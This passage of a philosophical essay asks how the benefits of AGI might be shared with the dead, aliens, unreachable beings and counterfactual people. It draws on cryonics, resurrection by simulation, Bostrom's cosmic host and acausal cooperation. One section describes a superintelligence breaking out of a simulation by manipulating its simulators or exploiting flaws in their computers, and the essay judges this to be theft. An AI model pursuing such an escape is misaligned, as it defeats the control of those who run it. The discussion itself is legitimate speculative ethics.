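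After AGI, a founder's terms could last much longer. AI guards of the kind Forethought describes could spend billions of years enforcing the terms set by a galaxy's first owner. Unless AGI ends ageing, people alive today will be dead in later centuries, and a strong duty to obey the dead would let them rule everyone born afterwards. So the wishes of the dead should probably have a time limit. Copyright already has one, which in the United States and the European Union is generally 70 years after the author's death.

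Copyright also shows a second way to give the dead a share, which is to pay their heirs. The recently dead often wanted this. It makes less sense for people who died long ago. Many of them died as children and left no descendants, while someone who had children two thousand years ago may be an ancestor of nearly everyone alive. Paying that person's descendants would be much like dividing the money among the living. And unless the dead person cared about these distant relatives, the payment benefits only the relatives.

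A third way is to continue what the dead made sacrifices for. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even if everyone now alive agreed to let humanity die out, doing so would wrong the people who sacrificed their lives or health for posterity. In their main example, Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, which shortens Michael's own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies within four months. Jeff seems to wrong Michael by wasting the gift, although he never promised him anything.

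The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns objects that betraying someone's trust requires a prior agreement. If she gives her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will pay for their children's education, and they renovate the kitchen instead, they haven't betrayed her. In their reply, *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard say that the neighbours do betray her trust but may be justified, because giving up the kitchen could be too much to ask. They add that nobody has to make a greater sacrifice for the dead than the dead made for them.

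That limit would rarely protect people who divide up galaxies, since they could leave most of them to later generations and hardly notice the loss. So this account gives the living another reason to provide for future people, and a reason not to risk extinction to get AGI sooner. Its main weakness as a way to repay the dead is that it covers few of them, only those who chose to make a great sacrifice for someone else's good. It leaves out most people, who worked to feed their families, and it leaves out the cotton picker, who had no choice and perhaps has the strongest complaint.

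### Bringing them back

The fourth way, restoring the dead to life, is the only one that would give them well-being or control over resources. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that people owe their lives to their ancestors and should resurrect them all in return. He wanted to do this by collecting the atoms of the dead, and expected the resurrected to settle other planets because the Earth would be too small for them.

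Cryonics, which the American physics teacher Robert Ettinger popularised in the 1960s, is more modest. A company cools a body or a brain to about −196 °C after death and stores it until someone can repair it. Ice damages the cells, and the chemicals that prevent ice from forming can be toxic. Nobody has revived a person stored this way. Turchin and Chernyakov nevertheless think, in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, that cryonics has the best chance of any method because it requires the fewest assumptions about minds and future technology.

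Turchin's *You Only Live Twice* proposes simulating history to bring back people who left no brain behind. An AI would gather DNA, archives and archaeological traces, then steer the simulation towards known events, such as Homer writing the *Iliad*. It would save each mind at death and move it to a pleasant afterlife. Turchin estimates that this would take the resources of no more than one solar system, so the resources needed would not be a good reason for the owners of 20 billion galaxies to refuse.

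Lost information is a much better reason. Turchin admits that almost no trace remains of many people, and that the AI would have to fill their places with mindless characters or generate them at random. In Turchin's example, Bob wants his dead friend John Smith back but remembers only the first letter of the surname. Bob would be content with any John whose surname starts with S, but John needs the surname to be Smith. A simulation could therefore comfort many people like Bob without giving anything to the dead. Turchin hopes that cooperation between branches of the multiverse could fill the gaps.

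Even a perfect copy might not be the same person. Turchin and Chernyakov distinguish how similar two minds are, which could in principle be measured, from whether an exact copy of a person would be that person, which nobody now knows how to test. Turchin's proposal assumes the copy would be the same person. If that is wrong, the AI would create billions of new people with false memories and give the dead nothing.

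Consent is also a problem, because nobody can ask the dead without first reviving them. Turchin suggests splitting people who don't want to return into versions that want to live and versions that don't, but this overrules the original person to please one of the versions. An even more serious objection is that the simulation could make people suffer again. Turchin would have it skip only unbearable suffering, by which he means something like burning to death, so the cotton picker might have to live through her enslavement again before anyone could compensate her for it.

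### Three people and one day

Suppose a government announces that it will divide the galaxies equally among everyone alive at noon on the first of June. Rosa, Viktor and Mei are retired teachers of the same age. Mei lives past the deadline. Rosa and Viktor both die the day before, but a cryonics company preserves Viktor's brain.

If shares depend on need, Mei gets one and Rosa doesn't. Viktor needs only liquid nitrogen for now, though he will need a lot if he ever wakes up. If shares depend on contribution, all three have the same claim, since none of them did anything for AGI on the first of June. Anyone who thinks Mei earned her share through a life of teaching has to explain how Rosa lost hers overnight.

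Equal standing towards unowned things is harder to apply. While Rosa was alive, nobody had a better claim to the galaxies than she did, but now she can't use them. Viktor is much like someone not yet born. He can't use a galaxy today, but if he wakes up he will have as good a claim as any other newcomer. A levy that pays newcomers as they arrive would cover him, and nobody would have to decide in advance whether cryonics works.

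Whether an agreement gives the dead a claim depends on its terms. The announcement excludes Rosa, but if she owned stock in an AI company, her heirs will inherit it. Viktor's contract binds the cryonics company and perhaps a trust he set up, but not the government, which counts him as dead.

About 62 million people die each year, or about 170,000 a day. At 2.5 galaxies per person, a one-day delay would therefore deprive people like Rosa of about 425,000 galaxies. Leaving births aside, each of the 8 billion survivors would gain around five million stars, on top of the 250 billion they were already due. The survivors would hardly notice the difference, so they could easily be generous to Rosa.

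The government could do this by giving a share to everyone alive on the day of the announcement and letting them leave it to whomever they like. Rosa would then know before she died that her grandchildren would get her galaxies, which would be worth something to her even if Epicurus was right. But someone else will have died the day before the announcement. Bequests also can't cover everything that AGI may bring. If it leads to a cure for ageing, Mei could live for centuries, while Rosa will have died a day too early to benefit.

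## Beings elsewhere in this universe and in other universes

Dai's first rule, equal shares for all humans who currently exist, already covers everyone on Earth. "Other places" must therefore mean places beyond it, and Dai's question mentions other universes as well. That could bring in four kinds of claimant:

- beings in the part of the universe that something leaving Earth could still reach
- beings too far away for anything from Earth ever to affect
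- inhabitants of other universes, or of other quantum branches of this one, if there are any
- people who would have lived if history had gone differently, but who never did

For everyone out of reach, a share would have to consist mainly of fulfilled wishes, as it does for most of the dead.

### Neighbours within reach

Nobody knows whether there are other civilisations within humanity's reach. Ord thinks we are probably alone in the affectable universe. But estimates by Robin Hanson and Tristan Cook suggest that humanity, if it expands, will eventually meet other expanding civilisations, and that aliens will settle this region if humanity doesn't.

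Humanity's equal share could be much smaller if other civilisations exist. Suppose each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach contains one civilisation. A rule that treats civilisations equally would give humanity one galaxy, or about 12 stars for each living person instead of 250 billion. A rule that counts individuals could give humanity much more or much less than one galaxy, depending on how many aliens there are.

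Sharing the benefits of AGI with aliens could mean helping them or leaving them resources that humans could take first. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld imagines the leader of a spacefaring civilisation that comes across a much weaker one. The weaker civilisation cannot yet harness the energy of its star, and its people suffer from diseases that the visitors could cure in an instant. The leader's advisers recommend destroying the weaker civilisation and taking what it has.

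The case for restraint is stronger than the case for help. Even people who deny that they owe strangers medicine usually agree that they may not kill them for their land. Restraint can also require little sacrifice. Setting aside the nearest thousand stars for one civilisation in every galaxy would take up about one star in 100 million. But a thousand stars is hardly an equal share if the visitors keep the other hundred billion, and the visitors aren't entitled to all of those just because the local civilisation can't reach them yet.

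Most alien life, if it exists, may be more like bacteria or deer than like astronomers. A comment under Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) argues that humanity shouldn't settle many star systems, because this would oppress other forms of life. Animals like deer have no use for a galaxy, so leaving them their planet and sun would give them nearly everything they could want from a share. If their descendants might become astronomers in 100 million years, the question of what share to leave for those descendants is much the same as for future people on Earth.

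Leaving resources for weaker civilisations doesn't help them if somebody else takes those resources. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, an essay about what alien competitors would mean for long-term priorities, sets out two hypotheses. The first is that spacefaring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity joins them. The second is that humanity would do about as much good with each unit of resources as those civilisations would. If the first is true, a galaxy that humans leave alone will probably go to whoever expands fastest, and a reserve for slower civilisations would have to be defended.

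The evidence on the second hypothesis is thin, since humans are the only example anyone can study. The essay quotes writers who think humans are unusually compassionate, and others who point to genocide and factory farming. But being able to make better use of something is a poor reason to take it from others who have a claim to it. Colonial powers often gave this reason for taking land.

### The cosmic host

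In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They could be galactic civilisations, superintelligent AIs, gods, or whoever runs our world if it is a simulation. If these beings have common norms, Bostrom thinks people have both moral and prudential reasons to respect those norms and to build AI that does so too. He compares this to sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with people who have all asked to keep the window open. A passenger strong enough to shut it anyway probably shouldn't.

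On this view, humanity doesn't get to decide the size of its own share. The norms might let each civilisation use part of the resources it controls for its own purposes. Bostrom lists ways to weight each civilisation's influence over the norms, such as one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy, or more votes for those who arrived earlier. He warns against choosing whichever scheme seems fairest to us and insisting on it.

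But unlike the passengers on the train, the cosmic host has made no request, as far as anyone knows. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea of such a host depends on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced AIs would want, whether aliens would expand, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. Bostrom also defines the host by its dominance, and if its norms gave nothing to weaker beings, obeying them might be prudent but would hardly be fair.

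A more modest part of the argument is more convincing. Bostrom observes that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one percent chance of a hundred. If human wants are that easy to satisfy, humanity would lose little by leaving most of the resources uncommitted until it knows what other beings exist.

### Beings beyond reach

The simplest argument against giving unreachable beings a share is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so leaving them out can't be unjust.

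The reply is that people here can do things that those beings value. Suppose an astronomer in an unreachable galaxy wants there to be as little suffering as possible, wherever it occurs. Someone on Earth who closes a factory farm fulfils a small part of her wish, though she will never know. Whether this benefits her is as disputed as it is for the dead, but the case is stronger for her because she is alive and still has the wish.

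Many distant beings would get nothing this way. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, who could not exist under our laws of physics and care only about their own species, so nothing that happens on Earth matters to them. Humans have broader concerns, but they too care more about what is near, and most aliens may have few wishes about galaxies they will never see.

It is also unclear why a wish about the Andromeda galaxy should give someone a claim to part of it. If two groups of castaways live on islands with no way to travel between them, the natural division is for each group to keep its own coconuts. This is bad luck for anyone on a barren island, but the people on the other island can't send them food.

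### Cooperation without contact

Oesterheld instead argues for fulfilling the wishes of unreachable beings because this may be the best way to get one's own wishes fulfilled. This is called acausal cooperation. Suppose Ada lives on Earth and Kel lives in a galaxy she can never affect. Each can produce either 10 units of something that only the producer values, or 8 units of something that both value, wherever it is. Judged by their own standards, their results are as follows:

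| | Kel makes what only Kel values | Kel makes what both value |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada makes what only Ada values** | Ada 10, Kel 10 | Ada 18, Kel 8 |
| **Ada makes what both value** | Ada 8, Kel 18 | Ada 16, Kel 16 |

The argument for making what both value goes like this:

1. Ada has good reason to think that Kel faces the same choice and reasons about it as she does.
2. Nothing Ada does can cause Kel to choose one way or the other.
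3. But if they reason alike, they will probably reach the same conclusion, so Ada's choice is evidence about Kel's.
4. If they are certain to choose alike, only two outcomes are possible. Either both get 10 or both get 16.
5. Ada should therefore make what both value, and Kel should do the same.

Causal decision theorists, who judge an action only by what it causes, reject the last step. Ada's choice doesn't affect Kel's, and whatever Kel does, Ada gets two more units by making what only she values. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent sided with causal decision theory on the standard test case and about 20 percent sided against it. Oesterheld's best reply is to imagine that Kel is an exact copy of Ada in the same situation. Ada then knows that they will choose alike, and it seems perverse to plan for outcomes in which they don't. No experiment can settle this,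 since a causal decision theorist can always say that the copy would have cooperated anyway.

Other quantum branches are a partial exception. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, the world constantly splits into branches with different histories. If Ada makes a commitment today, she causes all her later versions to keep it, so even a causal decision theorist could have a reason to commit them all to cooperating with each other. Her commitment doesn't affect branches that split off before she made it.

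A more practical worry is that real agents are not copies. If Ada and Kel choose alike with probability *p*, cooperating by making what both value gives her 8 + 8*p* units on average, and making what only she values gives her 10 + 8(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better only if *p* exceeds 62.5 percent. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who called this kind of reasoning "superrationality", put a similar choice to 20 friends and colleagues for a 1983 article. Fourteen refused to cooperate, and most of the six who cooperated gave reasons other than superrationality.

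Oesterheld answers that large numbers can make up for weak correlation. If Ada's cooperation raises each of a billion agents' chance of cooperating by one percentage point, she can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. But this helps her only if many of them make things she values. If each does a favour for one agent picked at random from the group, she can expect only one percent of a favour, however many agents there are. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to the subject, also finds in its worked example that cooperation is worthwhile, but that the result is sensitive to the assumed numbers.

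Ada also has to know what Kel values, and the example assumes she does. Oesterheld suggests studying how evolution and culture shape values, or leaving the problem to future AI. He adds that people don't know how common their own values are in the universe. That is a good reason not to assume that one's own values are common, but Ada still wouldn't know what to make.

The most serious objection to basing fair shares on acausal cooperation is that it is a bargain, and a bargain leaves out those with nothing to offer. Oesterheld's version does include weak civilisations that could never return a favour, because helping them is evidence that stronger ones will help us. But it excludes anyone who doesn't reason this way, which Oesterheld admits includes young children and most or all animals. They benefit only if one of the bargainers cares about them. The bargain can also serve terrible ends,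 as in Oesterheld's example of 20 sadists who cooperate so that each gets more hours to torture someone.

And if Ada decides not to cooperate, she breaks no promise to Kel. By Oesterheld's reasoning she has made a mistake about her own interests, but this doesn't give Kel grounds to complain.

### Goods that many minds value

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, does not currently treat this kind of cooperation as a research priority, according to its *Overview* of the work. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) has since used the idea of such cooperation to argue that even quite selfish people could have reason to spend most of their resources on things that others value too.

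A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. In Forethought's example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself, which nobody else cares about, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values a little. Each owner values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as happy civilisations, so if they act separately, they all choose simulations. If they all choose civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better by her own standard.

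Owners who could only bargain with each other would each be tempted to leave the contributing to others. Acausal cooperation removes this temptation, because an owner who keeps her galaxy for herself gets evidence that similar owners elsewhere are doing the same. Her choice should depend on how many correlated agents share her public-spirited values compared with how many share her private ones. If more than a thousand times as many share the public-spirited values, and all are equally correlated with her, she should switch to using her galaxy for those values. This would be true even of a dictator who owned everything within reach of Earth.

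Forethought's argument partly answers the objection about unknown values, since Ada would need to know only what most minds value, not what Kel in particular wants. The number of agents also matters under this argument, because every agent values what every other agent makes. But beings with unusual values would get little or nothing. Forethought concedes that popular goods, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers, could be worthless or bad. The argument also fails for people who spend a fixed fraction of their money on altruism no matter how much good it does, which is roughly how people behave today.

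### Larger universes, and people who never lived

In the cases so far, others might claim part of Earth's resources. Dai's 2018 essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste* considers how we might gain access to the resources of other universes. If many universes exist, some may have vastly more computing power than ours, and computers there may be running simulations of our universe. A superintelligence descended from us could use part of our resources to search for such universes and work out how to influence them. It might persuade the simulators to let us out of the simulation, or exploit a flaw in their computers or their psychology.

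Dai thinks a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, might find far more value there than in all the galaxies we can reach. But the plan involves many philosophical questions on which nobody can get feedback from experience, so Dai advises making humanity and its AIs better at philosophy first. Dai is unsure whether the idea is a case of Pascal's mugging, in which someone hands over his wallet for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. The plan also raises a problem of fairness that the essay doesn't discuss. If the simulators have a claim to their own universe, exploiting their psychology to get hold of it looks like theft.

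Dai had also suggested that a total utilitarian should have been willing to trade power in a small universe for power in a large one, and might now act as if the deal had been made. Similar reasoning could favour people who exist only in counterfactual worlds. Oesterheld illustrates this with a perfect predictor who tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor asks you for $100. On heads, you get $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, paying gets you nothing, but Oesterheld thinks you should pay anyway.

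Suppose a coin toss in 1900 determined which of two sets of people would build AGI. Before the toss, both sets might have wanted the winners to create the losers and give them a share. In the debate among alignment researchers about how to divide resources after AGI, one commenter saw a stronger case for giving resources to people who would have lived early in counterfactual worlds than for giving them to future people. This is presumably because the early people would have decided whether to help us, while future people arrive after the resources have been divided.

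The commenter's argument assumes that people can have meaningful preferences about never being born. If nobody has a claim to be created, those who never lived have no claim, while people born in 2400 will exist and be able to object. Human genes alone allow for far more possible people than anyone could create, and whoever chose among them could pick the ones they liked.

Some philosophers hold that every possible world exists. If they are right, counterfactual people are real and live somewhere else. But then everything that can happen does happen somewhere, whatever anyone does, so no action seems better than any other, as Oesterheld notes.

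### Infinitely many claimants

Even without other universes, ours may be infinite and contain infinitely many inhabited planets. Dividing the galaxies near Earth equally would then give each claimant nothing, but an unequal division could give everyone something. One claimant could get half, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, though the thousandth would get less than one part in 10³⁰⁰.

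Infinity also causes trouble for theories that judge the world by adding up well-being. Bostrom (2011) points out in *Infinite Ethics* that an infinite world may contain infinite amounts of both good and bad. A person can change only a finite amount, and adding a finite number to an infinite one leaves it the same size, so it seems that nothing anyone does makes the world better or worse. *Infinities in ethics* uses saving the whales as an example, since there will be infinitely many whales whether or not anyone saves the ones here. Bostrom finds that the proposed repairs work only partly and have severe side effects. One is "fanaticism", a willingness to sacrifice anything for a tiny chance of an infinite payoff.

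Tarsney and Wilkinson are more hopeful in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*. They argue that, under many extensions of such theories, people who can affect only a finite part of the universe can reason as if only that part existed. Saving the whales is an improvement because it makes things better here and changes nothing elsewhere. This seems right for ordinary actions, but someone who accepts acausal cooperation may not be able to reason this way. If infinitely many agents make the same choice as Ada, her choice is tied to an infinite difference. Tarsney and Wilkinson grant that actions with infinite effects raise substantial unsolved problems.

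Giving distant beings less weight could make the total finite, but it would be unfair. If a claim lost one percent of its weight with every thousand light years, the weights would add up to a finite number and everyone could have a share. But two people with the same needs would get different shares merely because one lives farther from Earth, which is no fairer than giving someone less because she was born later. The shares would also depend on which planet is at the centre, so Kel could apply the same rule from Kel's own planet and get a different share for everyone.

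Weighting by probability is fair when it reflects real doubt about whether the claimants exist. If a galaxy has a 10 percent chance of being inhabited, it makes sense to spend less on protecting its inhabitants than if we were certain they existed. But in an infinite universe, infinitely many of the claimants do exist, and calling some of them improbable doesn't make them less real. Quantum branches are a harder case, because physics gives each branch a weight. Bostrom mentions the view that branches with less weight should count for less in our decisions, but their inhabitants would presumably feel hunger as much as those in other branches.

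Each civilisation could still be fair by giving equal consideration to everyone its own resources can reach, without assigning a weight to everyone who exists. The number of people within reach is finite at any one time, so the resources could be divided among them, and distance would exclude people only where it makes delivery impossible. An infinite universe also has room for infinitely many civilisations, each with billions of galaxies within reach.
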